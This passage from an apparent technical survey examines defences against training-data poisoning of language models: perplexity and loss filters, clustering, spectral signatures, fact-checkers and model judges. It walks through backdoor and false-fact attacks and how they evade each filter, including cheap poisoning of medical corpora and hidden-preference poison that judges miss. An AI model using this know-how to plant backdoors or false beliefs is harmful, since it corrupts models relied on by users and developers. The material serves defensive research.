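The filter did worse on all three datasets than randomly flagging 5% of inputs, which would catch about 5% of the poison.

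An AUROC of 0.098 means that a random poisoned tweet has higher perplexity than a random clean one only about one time in ten. The scores therefore separate the two groups, but in the opposite direction from what the filter assumes. Flagging unusually low perplexity instead changes each AUROC from A to 1 − A, which gives 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916 for the three datasets. Wu and colleagues note that reversing the filter in this way may help.

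The reversed filter might be practical, but an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't show that it would be. If 9.8% of clean tweets scored below every poisoned tweet and the rest scored above, the reversed AUROC would still be 0.902, yet the developer would have to discard nearly a tenth of the clean data before catching any poison. The real overlap is probably less unfavourable, but the results don't include the share of poison that the reversed filter would catch at a 5% false-positive rate.

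The separation may also have little to do with poisoning. The poisoned texts about AI were generated, while the clean examples were real tweets, which tend to contain slang, hashtags and spelling mistakes. A filter could separate them by detecting polished writing. On MMLU, where the poisoned and clean questions came from the same source and differed mainly in format, the AUROC was much closer to 0.5.

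If low perplexity mostly reflects polished writing, a reversed filter, which removes low-perplexity text, will discard polished clean text. This could include standard definitions, carefully edited explanations and legal boilerplate. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted financial documents had a mean perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for clean ones, and the AUROC was 0.197. The paper warns that reversing the filter would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. The filter would discard even more clean text if a developer used a language model to rewrite web pages before training, because much of the clean data would then be unusually predictable too.

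A developer could flag text with either unusually high or unusually low perplexity, since rare strings raise perplexity and machine-written poison often lowers it. With a false-positive limit of 5%, this might mean discarding the top 2.5% and the bottom 2.5%. Each cutoff would catch less poison than a filter that discarded the full 5% from the correct end. An attacker could also try to keep the poison's perplexity in the middle of the range by copying the style of the clean data.

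Wu and colleagues got even more extreme results filtering by training loss. After two epochs, the AUROC was 0.029 on MMLU and rounded to 0.000 on the other two datasets. Nearly every poisoned example in those two datasets had a lower loss than nearly every clean one. Wan and colleagues, who also measured loss after two epochs, had found the opposite.

The likely reason is that the models had learned these backdoors much faster. After two epochs, the backdoors in Wu's experiment worked more than 90% of the time, compared with 21.4% in Wan's. The poisoned outputs were also easy to predict once a model had learned the pattern, because every poisoned tweet had the same label and every poisoned request got a direct refusal.

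Reversing the filter, so that it flags the lowest losses, looks much more promising here. Even allowing for rounding, an AUROC of 0.000 implies that the reversed filter would have caught at least 95% of the poison in the tweets and in FalseReject at a 1% false-positive rate. For MMLU, the reversed AUROC would be 0.971, which is also good.

The developer would still have to know whether to remove examples with high loss or low loss. The poisoned examples start with high loss and end with low loss, and somewhere in between their loss is similar to that of clean examples. The filter would also remove clean examples that a model learns quickly, such as duplicates and stock replies. Losing duplicates does little harm, but a general assistant needs legitimate refusals of dangerous requests in its training data, and these may be as repetitive as the planted refusals.

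### False facts and faulty explanations

There doesn't seem to be a published test of perplexity filtering on training data with false facts placed in ordinary text on the same subject, or with wrong answers and wrong explanations. Liang and colleagues included a false fact among their payloads, that the mathematical constant e is 3.14. But their attack inserts the payload into unrelated answers, where a filter can detect the interruption, and they don't report detection results for each payload separately.

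The closest test of faulty reasoning is in *Thought-Transfer*, which compared 100 altered reasoning traces with 100 clean ones. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the altered traces also flagged 18% of the clean ones, so there is no sign of a strong signal. However, the altered traces were about organic chemistry and the clean ones covered other subjects, including physics and crossword puzzles, so differences between subjects could have hidden a weak signal or created a false one.

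*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) used a 27-billion-parameter model to measure the perplexity of biased and benign answers in fine-tuning data. The biased answers averaged 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the benign ones, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to discard the benign answers first.

Perplexity filters score documents in retrieval databases in the same way, and researchers have tested more kinds of fluent poison there. In *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), the AUROC was 0.53 for poison written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is close to guessing. It was 0.68 for poison written by a Llama model, but catching 80% of that poison meant flagging 60% of the clean text. *MIRAGE* (2025) compared several attacks and found that a perplexity filter easily spotted text that a program had optimised token by token, but not the paper's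 own fluent, misleading documents.

Given these results, ordinary perplexity filtering would probably not catch the fever poison in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. If it did separate the poisoned questions from the clean ones, that might be because a language model wrote the poisoned questions, while the clean ones came from medical exams.

Training loss is a better candidate for detecting false facts, because a pretrained model already knows many of the correct answers. Before fine-tuning, the model in the fever experiment answered about 80% of fever questions and 82% of other questions correctly. If it did equally well on the training questions, a filter that flagged every example whose answer differed from the model's would flag at least 100 of the 125 poisoned examples and about 230 of the 1,300 clean ones. Poison would make up about 30% of the flagged examples, compared with 8.8%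 of the whole dataset.

This is a rough estimate of an untested filter, and it leaves out the false explanations. An explanation placed before the answer could make the wrong answer easier to predict and so lower its loss. The method also depends on what the model has already learned. It might catch a false claim about the typical fever pattern of typhoid, but a small model that had never learned how many people the Australian police arrested for arson would have no basis for assigning the false number a higher loss than the true one.

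## Looking for statistical outliers and clusters

A perplexity filter scores each example separately. Other filters compare the examples, on the assumption that poisoned ones resemble one another and differ from clean ones. This assumption works poorly for false statements that have nothing else in common, but it suits the marmalade-moon prank, because its 100 questions share a phrase and its 100 answers name the same brand of boots.

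The result depends on how the filter measures similarity between examples. It may count words, or it may use a model to turn each example into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, so that texts the model processes in similar ways get similar numbers. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the filter looks for points that lie apart from the rest.

### Comparing word counts

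*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that needs only word counts and a reference dataset. For each word, the filter divides the count in the suspect dataset by the count in the reference, then flags examples that contain words with unusually high ratios. It gives words missing from the reference a count of one to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the seed company has an older, trusted set of 10,000 gardening answers. "Marmalade" never appears in it but appears 100 times in the new set, so its ratio is 100. "Shade" appears 800 times in the old set and, because of the tomato prank, 900 times in the new one, so its ratio is about 1.1. A few extra questions about ferns could cause the same increase.

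Draganov and colleagues first tried the filter on known attacks. It caught every example containing the inserted word "BadMagick" and flagged no clean ones. When it used a clean version of the same dataset as a reference, it also caught every example in a set that gives a model the persona of Hitler, but none in a set about Israeli dishes. Against their own attack, which hides a preference in short, ordinary answers, it flagged at most 5.4% of the poisoned examples, not much more than the 3.6% it flagged in a clean dataset.

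The reference also has to resemble the suspect data. If the seed company used news articles as its reference, "mulch" and "aphid" would look far more suspicious than "shade".

### Clustering a model's activations

A word count can't find a trigger based on sentence structure. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look instead at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They designed the method for classifiers.

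The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then groups the examples by label and compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers. The k-means algorithm divides each label's examples into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

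Looking for outliers and clusters can work because a model classifies poisoned examples for a different reason than clean examples with the same label. In a text experiment, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues took positive film reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" and labelled them negative. The model classifies ordinary negative reviews as negative because they criticise the film, but it classifies the poisoned ones as negative because of the signature, and its activations reflect this difference.

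When 10% of the negative class was poisoned, the method separated the poison perfectly, producing one cluster of 4,798 reviews and another of 479. The main words in the smaller cluster included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which a reader would not expect in negative reviews.

K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether either contains poison. A very uneven split suggests poison, because clean classes in these experiments split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. A more reliable check is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and have it label the removed examples. The retrained model correctly labelled 95% of the poisoned reviews as positive.

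Searches for outliers and clusters rely largely on poisoned examples having the wrong label, as when a positive review stands out among those labelled negative. A chatbot's training data usually has no such classes. If a defender clusters all of the data together, the clusters may reflect subject, language or format rather than poisoning.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use a model's internal representations but give each example a score. They average the representations of all the examples with a given label and subtract the average from each one, which is called centring. They then find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. If rᵢ is the representation of example i, r̄ is the average and v is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, the score is:

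τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The dot product measures how far the example lies from the average along v, and squaring it treats examples on either side of the average alike. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many from the top of the ranking, and retrains the model.

Here is a small case in which each representation has only two numbers. The average is (3, 2).

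| Example | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Clean | (3, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Clean | (3, 3) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squares of the centred first coordinates add up to 24, and those of the second add up to 4. The two coordinates don't vary together, so the direction of greatest variance is v = (1, 0). Each example's score is therefore the square of its centred first coordinate, and the poisoned example scores highest.

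The poison itself largely determines this direction. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the average poisoned example is a distance Δ from the average clean one, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. In the table, ε is 0.2 and Δ is 5, so the poison adds 4 to a total variance of 4.8.

If the clean examples vary more, with second coordinates of −3 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, the direction of greatest variance becomes (0, 1). The poisoned example hasn't moved, but it now scores 0 while every clean example scores 25, so a defender would discard clean data and keep the poisoned example.

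Rare poison has the same problem. At a poison rate ε of 1%, it adds only about 0.01Δ² to the variance, so it would have to lie about ten standard deviations from the clean data to match a natural variance of σ². Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups when Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The proof therefore covers distances of at least about 8 standard deviations at a poison rate of 10%, and 24 at 1%. They did not try to find the smallest distance that works, so the method may succeed at shorter distances.

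In Tran and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, adding 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 was enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The filter often removed all the poison, and retraining brought the attack's success rate to within 1 percentage point of a clean model's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues think training makes the trigger stand out because the model learns to rely on it.

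An attacker can evade this filter by making poisoned images that a model represents much like clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on sets of 800 images, each with 100 poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images per set, but in most tests none of them were poisoned. Choosing 135 at random would have found about 17.

The filter's settings also matter. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), earlier researchers had detected triggers in simple code models at high rates with spectral signatures, often by scoring examples along several directions instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 combinations of settings on nine attacks against models that summarise computer code. The usual settings were not the best for six of the nine attacks. In one attack, the trigger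 was randomly generated code that never runs. With 5% of the data poisoned, this attack still succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with the best ones.

Poor settings may therefore explain some of the reported failures of spectral signatures. But Le and colleagues found the best settings by measuring how well each attack worked after filtering, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. No combination of settings was best for every attack, and one attack succeeded 99% of the time even with the best settings. At a poison rate of 1%, the average success rate was 10.8% when the defence used at least ten directions and 97.8% when it used fewer. At higher poison rates, using fewer directions worked slightly better.

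### Isolation forests

An isolation forest looks for individual examples that are easy to separate from the rest. It picks one number in the representation at random and splits the examples into two groups at a random point in that number's range. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every example is alone. The full set of splits is called a tree. Unusual examples tend to need fewer splits, so an example gets a higher suspicion score when its average number of splits over many trees is lower.

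Suppose five examples have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The first cut, made at random between 1 and 20, has a 16 in 19 (84%) chance of landing between 4 and 20, which isolates the last example. Isolating the example at 3 takes at least two cuts.

If ten poisoned examples all had values close to 20, the first cut would probably separate them as a group, and the program would need more cuts to isolate each one. Building each tree from a small random sample reduces this problem because fewer poisoned examples end up in the same tree.

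An isolation forest can detect poisoned examples that don't resemble one another, but each one must differ from the clean data. Varied falsehoods may not meet that condition, because a false statement can look like a true one. "Tomatoes fruit best in deep shade", for example, has the vocabulary, length and grammar of ordinary gardening advice. Draganov and colleagues ran an isolation forest on embeddings of their training examples, and their attack still worked afterwards.

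Newer anomaly detectors have also struggled with natural-looking text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three on 5,040 clean examples, mostly about mathematics, and 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model reveal other contributors' questions. Each detector was applied to the questions, the answers and the two together, and five of these nine combinations caught no poisoned examples. The best combination caught 39% of them, and 37% of its flags were correct, compared with about 2% for flagging at random.

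### Answers that repeat

Free-text answers have no labels to sort by, but poisoned ones may repeat the same wording. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RFTC, a two-step filter that uses this repetition instead of looking for the trigger.

A small reference model, preferably one that the attacker had no chance to poison, first answers every question in the dataset. The filter then splits each answer in the dataset into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also appear in the reference model's answer. If the share is below 10% for any sentence, the filter flags the example as suspicious. On translations, this step flagged nearly all the poisoned examples but also 11% to 15% of the clean ones.

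The filter then gives each word in a suspicious answer a TF-IDF score, which rises with the word's frequency in that answer and falls with the number of other answers that contain it. K-means groups answers with similar scores into up to ten clusters. The filter treats the most spread-out cluster as clean and deletes the rest.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RFTC on two collections of Chinese–English translations, IWSLT2017 and WMT18, and on CoQA, a set of questions and answers about short passages. They planted backdoors triggered by rare words, by pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or by a sentence structure, at poison rates from 1% to 5%. The table shows the true-positive rates.

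| Dataset | Rare word | Pair of interjections | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| WMT18 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| CoQA | 96.1% | 95.9% | 98.2% |

The false-positive rate was 0.0% in all nine cases, and none of the backdoors worked after the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered data. ONION, with its threshold set to zero, also caught all of the rare-word poison, but it flagged 59% to 85% of the clean examples.

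These are excellent results, but the payloads were easy for this method to detect. Each poisoned answer ended with a fixed sentence from a very short list. In CoQA, for example, a correct answer might be followed by "But I may be lying to you." Answers that end in the same sentence share several words that are rare elsewhere, so their TF-IDF scores are similar whatever the rest of the answer is about.

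Even with fixed payloads, the filter needs enough copies of each one. On a sample of 10,000 translations with a 1% poison rate, it caught only 65.4% of the rare-word poison. That attack used three payload sentences, so the filter may have missed one of the three clusters. Without the reference model, clustering at the same poison rate wrongly flagged 23% to 44% of clean examples. The reference step helps by raising the share of poison among the examples it flags. If it flags all 100 poisoned examples and 15% of the 9,900 clean ones, about 6% of the flagged examples are poisoned, compared with 1% of the full sample.

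The filter also deletes some examples from nearly any dataset, because it keeps only one cluster of suspicious examples. On the three datasets without poison, it removed between 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples.

RFTC would probably catch the boots prank, because all 100 answers recommend the same brand. The tomato prank could get past the first step. If the reference model writes "Tomatoes fruit best in full sun" and the poisoned answer is "Tomatoes fruit best in deep shade", three of the five two-word sequences match. That 60% overlap is far above the 10% threshold, so the filter wouldn't send the false answer to the clustering step. The filter would flag an answer with very different wording, but it would also flag many good answers to an open-ended question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging open-ended answers remains difficult.

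### Insecure code without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested these detectors on poison with no trigger and no repeated payload. The training data paired descriptions of programming tasks with Python code. In the poisoned examples, the code performed the described task but contained a security flaw. Improta fine-tuned three fairly small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on about 1,200 examples, of which 5% to 20% were poisoned.

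The study reports F1, which combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned:

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. F1 depends on the poison rate, so it helps to compare each score with what a detector would get by flagging everything. The table gives the spectral method's scores for CodeT5+, the model on which it worked best.

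| Poison rate | Spectral signatures | Static analysis | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

Activation clustering reached at most 0.40, on AST-T5 at a poison rate of 20%. On clean data, it wrongly flagged from about 1% to 61% of the examples, depending on the model and the clustering method.

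F1 is a slightly unfair measure of spectral signatures because the filter flagged about 10% of the data at every poison rate. At 20% poison, it could therefore have scored no higher than 0.67. Half of its flags on CodeT5+ were correct at that rate, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so it had found some signal. On CodeBERT, however, only about four of the 120 examples it flagged were poisoned, far fewer than the 24 or so expected by chance.

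The choice of representation may explain much of this failure. Improta took the representation from the model's encoder, which reads the task description, but the attack changes the code and changes the description little or not at all. The spectral filter was therefore mostly comparing ordinary descriptions with each other. Representing the description and the code together would be a fairer test, although the insecure code might still not stand out.

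Static analysis did best, although it doesn't look for outliers. Improta used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. At a poison rate of 5%, Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. It did better because it checks for insecure code directly, but it can find only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already written a rule for.

### Poisoned preferences

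In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data instead. Each training example in direct preference optimisation (DPO) contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The attack swaps the two answers so that the model learns to prefer the harmful one. The backdoor version also adds a fixed trigger to the end of the request.

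The researchers used 42,537 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. They first trained a model on the clean data, then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the pairs where it favoured the harmless answer most strongly. Poisoning 0.5% of the data this way, or about 212 pairs, was enough to make a model noticeably more harmful. GPT-4 rated the answers of a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After five epochs, answers given with the trigger averaged 3.42, compared with 2.26 when the attack used a random 0.5% of the pairs. When the attack selected 5% of the pairs by the same method, the average was 4.32.

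The attack that poisoned 0.5% of the data needed a trigger. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the data, even when they chose the pairs carefully, and they consider that much poisoning impractical.

They tested three kinds of anomaly detection, all with 5% of the data poisoned:

| Signal | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral score | Remove the top 10% | Poisoned and clean examples did not separate |
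| Gradients | Group the examples into 5 or 10 clusters | The mostly poisoned clusters held only 1 to 5 examples |
| Training loss | Remove the 10% with the highest loss | Missed most of the poison |
| Training loss | Remove the 10% with the lowest loss | Caught about 60% of the carefully chosen poison, but little of the rest |

The claim that 0.5% poison evades detection therefore combines results from two experiments. It is probably true of the spectral filter, since poison at 0.5% adds about a tenth as much variance as poison at 5%. But *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), a longer version of the paper, describes a spectral test on one model, Mistral 7B, using its last two layers and a single direction. That test is limited, given what Le and colleagues found about settings.

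The backdoor probably didn't form a cluster, despite its fixed trigger, because little else about the poisoned examples was uniform. The requests covered many kinds of harm, and the answers were already in the dataset. A short phrase at the end of a request may barely change how a model represents the whole conversation. However, none of the three detectors counted words, which should make a rare trigger that appears 212 times easy to find.

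### When false statements would cluster

Suppose an attacker plants false answers on 100 subjects, and each false answer's representation is a distance d from where a true answer's would be. If these shifts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the average shift is d/√100, or a tenth of d. The extra variance depends on the square of that average, so it is about a hundredth of what 100 identical shifts would produce. Clustering is no more likely to work, because a false answer about leeks will usually resemble true answers about leeks more than false answers about roses.

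The false answers would share a common signal if the model represented false statements differently from true ones on every subject. This requires a model that has already learned the truth, and training on the poisoned data might weaken the difference. In Improta's experiment, the code was insecure in many different ways, and any common signal was too weak to be useful.

A single repeated falsehood is more likely to form a cluster. All the poisoned tomato answers replace sun with shade, so their representations might shift in the same direction. But they share a subject with honest tomato answers, so a filter could easily put the poisoned and honest answers in one cluster. A defender could avoid this by examining only the tomato answers, where the two kinds of advice might separate.

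The defender would then have to decide which cluster is false. Deleting the smaller one would tend to remove the correct answers, because false answers usually outnumber correct ones when poisoning succeeds.

False statements are much easier to find when they share a feature unrelated to their content. An attacker who asks one language model for 100 false answers, with the same instructions each time, may get 100 answers of similar length with similar openings and the same formatting. A filter could group them without any information about tomatoes. The mismatched number of options in the fever questions was a feature of this kind. Copying also leaves a trace, because exact or nearly exact copies form a very tight cluster.

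An attacker can remove many of these traces by using several models, varying the instructions or changing only a few words in existing answers. Style is also a less useful clue if the clean data comes from language models too.

Honest data also forms clusters. For example, one contractor may have written 300 answers about roses in the same cheerful tone, or a company may have generated its answers about refunds from a template. A filter that deletes every tight cluster would delete these too. It would be safer to have someone who knows the subject read a few examples from each cluster, which takes far less time than reading the whole dataset.

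## Checking what the text says: fact-checkers and language-model judges

Word counts, perplexity and clustering depend on how a text looks, not on whether it is true, so they can all miss a false claim such as "Tomatoes fruit best in deep shade". A gardener would spot the error, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an article about health systems, calls expert screening of training data impractical and prohibitively expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the check. Some programs compare a text's claims with a database of known facts, while others use a language model to judge whether the text looks wrong.

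### False medicine in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training dataset, using false medical text. They also tested a fact-checker meant to limit the damage.

They first sorted The Pile's sources by how easily an outsider could have added text. Most of the medical content came from PubMed, a US government collection of medical research, which they considered well protected. Common Crawl, Stack Exchange and several other sources were open to almost anyone. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that about 27% of medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources.

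Alber and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50,000 fake medical articles, averaging 600 tokens, that contradicted accepted medicine. They trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, replacing a small share of the ordinary text with these articles. To measure the harm, they gave each model the name of a medical concept followed by a word such as "treatment" or "risks", had it continue the text, and reviewed hundreds of the passages by hand.

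The lowest poison rate that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens. Artsi and colleagues report an increase of 4.8%. Most of the prompts were as ordinary as a disease's name followed by "symptoms", so a user could get a harmful answer without trying to, although Artsi and colleagues describe the prompts as adversarial.

The poisoned models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, including MedQA, which Xie and colleagues used in the fever experiment. Broad exams barely test any one subject. Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on medical exams, which would leave their scores little room to fall.

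The fake articles cost less than $100 in total. The 4-billion-parameter models were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.001% is about a million tokens, or 1,750 articles. At the same price, those would cost less than $4. This doesn't include the work of getting the articles into a real dataset, which was not part of the simulation.

Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways of making poisoned models safer, and none significantly reduced the harm. They told the models to follow the best medical evidence, gave them relevant research abstracts from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The first two may have had little chance of working, because the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents.

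### Looking up claims in a knowledge graph

Because the benchmarks missed the poisoning, Alber and colleagues built a screen that checks a model's answers before anyone relies on them. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets, such as "metformin / may treat / type 2 diabetes". The screen has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and extracts its medical claims as triplets. It leaves out any that are too vague to check.
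2. A small language model turns the concepts and relationship in each triplet into embeddings, and the program finds the closest match in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains an exact match, the program uses that instead.
3. The program looks for the matched triplet in the graph. If it is there, the claim counts as true, and otherwise it counts as false.
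4. If the original claim contained a negation, the program reverses the verdict.

For example, "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches the triplet "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke". The graph doesn't contain this triplet, so the triplet is judged false and the sentence, which negates it, is judged true.

The graph contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, which other researchers had extracted from PubMed with software. Any true claim missing from the graph, such as a new discovery, counts as misinformation.

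On whole passages, the screen had a recall (true-positive rate) of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3%, which gives an F1 score of 85.7%. Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, but that would make the F1 score 86.3%. They may have copied the screen's recall on individual claims, which is 81.3%.

### How good is an F1 score of 85.7%?

An F1 score can be high simply because most test passages are harmful. Alber and colleagues also report that the screen classified 78.1% of passages correctly, which is enough to work out the false-positive rate.

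Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen missed 8.1% of those, or 0.081h of all passages. It correctly flagged 0.919h, and since this was 80.3% of everything it flagged, it also wrongly flagged about 0.225h. Together these errors made up 21.9% of the passages:

0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219

This gives an h of about 0.71, so about 29% of the passages were harmless. The screen wrongly flagged 0.225 × 0.71, or about 16% of all passages, so its false-positive rate was about 56%.

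A screen that flagged every passage would have had a recall of 100%, a precision of 71% and an F1 score of about 83%. The knowledge graph's F1 score was only two or three points higher.

The screen did worse than flagging everything when Alber and colleagues used a different graph, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government resource that links medical vocabularies. Its F1 score was 81.8%. They found that UMLS contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships in their test, so the screen treated nearly every true claim as false.

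The lookup itself works well, with an F1 score of 99.3% on triplets taken directly from the first graph, some of them shuffled to make them false. This test is easy because every true claim is in the graph by design. The screen's errors on real passages must therefore come mostly from extracting claims, from matching them to the graph, or from gaps in the graph.

In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a less rigid method. Their program finds the shortest path through the UMLS between a claim's two concepts and scores the claim from −1 to 1. The score is higher when the relationships along the path resemble the one in the claim, and tends to be lower when the path is long. These scores agreed better with doctors' judgements than several other automatic measures did.

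Zhou and colleagues exclude a claim as unverifiable if the program can't find its concepts in the graph. This should reduce false alarms, but a false claim about an obscure drug would also go unchecked. Their score for a whole answer is the average over its claims, so an answer with one dangerous claim and many true ones can still score high. If nine claims score 0.8 and one scores −0.5, the average is 0.67. A defender would also need to look at the lowest claim score.

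### From model answers to a whole corpus

Both medical fact-checkers examine what a model has written. Neither team used its method to clean training data, where the poison is much rarer than in their tests.

The 104.7 billion tokens in the larger training run would make about 175 million passages of 600 tokens each. Suppose 1% of those passages are medical and contain all 1,750 poisoned articles. With the error rates above, Alber and colleagues' screen would flag about 1,600 poisoned passages and nearly a million harmless ones. About one in 600 flagged passages would be poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 of all the medical passages.

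Deleting everything the screen flagged would remove most of the poisoned text, but also more than half of the legitimate medical text. The screen would need a far lower false-positive rate before developers of medical models could use it this way.

The fact-checker would also need to check more kinds of claim. The graph contains relationships such as "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication". These don't obviously cover doses, or how a typhoid fever rises and falls, the subject of a planted error in the fever experiment. Outside medicine, a developer would need a reliable graph for every subject in the corpus, including gardening. Programs often build these graphs from published text, so an attacker who got false articles into the sources could corrupt the fact-checker too.

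Checking claims is more realistic for small fine-tuning datasets. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes splitting training answers into individual claims and removing the unsupported ones. One filter checked claims against reference documents, and another used the model's own judgements of what was true. The second filter left in more claims that the documents didn't support, yet models trained on its output gave more factual answers. Both filters were meant to reduce ordinary errors rather than detect poisoning.

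A small quality classifier is practical to run on a whole corpus, but it rates how well a text is written, not whether it is true. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), such a classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. That attack wasn't designed to produce natural-looking text, however, and a well-written fake medical article would probably get a good rating.

### Asking a language model to judge

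A language-model judge is an ordinary language model with written instructions. A program gives it the training examples, usually one at a time, and it outputs a yes or no, or a score, for each.

The results depend heavily on how much the judge's instructions reveal about the attack. If the seed company asked whether each gardening answer contains anything suspicious, the judge would have to notice the tomato advice by itself. A company that had heard about the prank could ask the much easier question of whether the answer says that tomatoes like shade, but it could also just search for "tomatoes" and "shade".

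*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* tested a language-model judge that was given no information about the attack. The poison added advertising for an invented company to otherwise useful answers. In a training set of 10,000 examples, 25 poisoned ones made a model advertise the company in 69% of its answers to the targeted task. The judge, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2, checked each example for many kinds of bias and scored it from 1 to 10. The poisoned examples got low scores, and the distribution of those scores was indistinguishable from that of clean examples.

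This was a hard test for the judge because the attackers had revised their examples using scores from a smaller, closely related Qwen2 model. The clean examples came from different tasks, such as summarising news, so they don't show how the judge would score unpoisoned answers to the targeted task. An invented company name that appears in every poisoned example should also be easy to find by counting words.

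The researchers accept that a judge told about the advertising could probably flag it. As a compromise, they suggest separate rules for each task. For instance, a summary of a product review should not recommend other products. This would catch the advertising without the defender needing to know which company was behind it, but the researchers did not test the idea.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested a judge with more specific criteria, including relevance, safety and confidentiality. Like the paper's anomaly detectors, the judge had limited success. It had little to flag because the poisoned examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

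Zhou and colleagues point out that models used as fact-checkers can invent things and that attackers can poison them too. A judge trained on the same web text as the model it protects might also have learned the same falsehood.

The reasoning model that Foerster and colleagues used to look for faulty logic took about 45 seconds per example. At that speed, one copy of the model would take 143 years to check 100 million documents, and a thousand copies would take about 52 days. A judge that only has to answer yes or no would be much faster.

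### The same filters on several kinds of poison

Most studies test their defences on a single attack. Draganov and colleagues' experiments on Phantom Transfer come closest to testing one set of filters on several kinds of poison.

Their main filters were the word count described earlier and a judge, each in a basic and an informed version. The informed word count compares the data with a clean version of it. The basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, reads up to 1,000 random examples, describes anything suspicious, and then checks every example against that description. The informed judge instead gets a full description of the attack, including its target and the signs to look for.

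Draganov and colleagues ran these filters on known attacks and then on their own attack. To make their poison, they instructed a model to favour a particular religion, politician or country while writing short, ordinary answers, then filtered out any visible reference to the favoured subject.

| Poison | Version of filters | Caught by word count | Caught by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger word | Basic | 100% | 100% |
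| Facts that give a model the persona of Hitler | Informed | 100% | 100% |
| Trivia about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden preference | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Hidden preference | Informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The ranges cover four targets, which were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

The judge noticed the trigger word without any help, but it also flagged 6% of the clean examples in that dataset because they were harmful in some other way. The judge did better than the word count on the dishes. It recognised every poisoned example when it knew what to look for, even though no word was frequent enough to set off the count.

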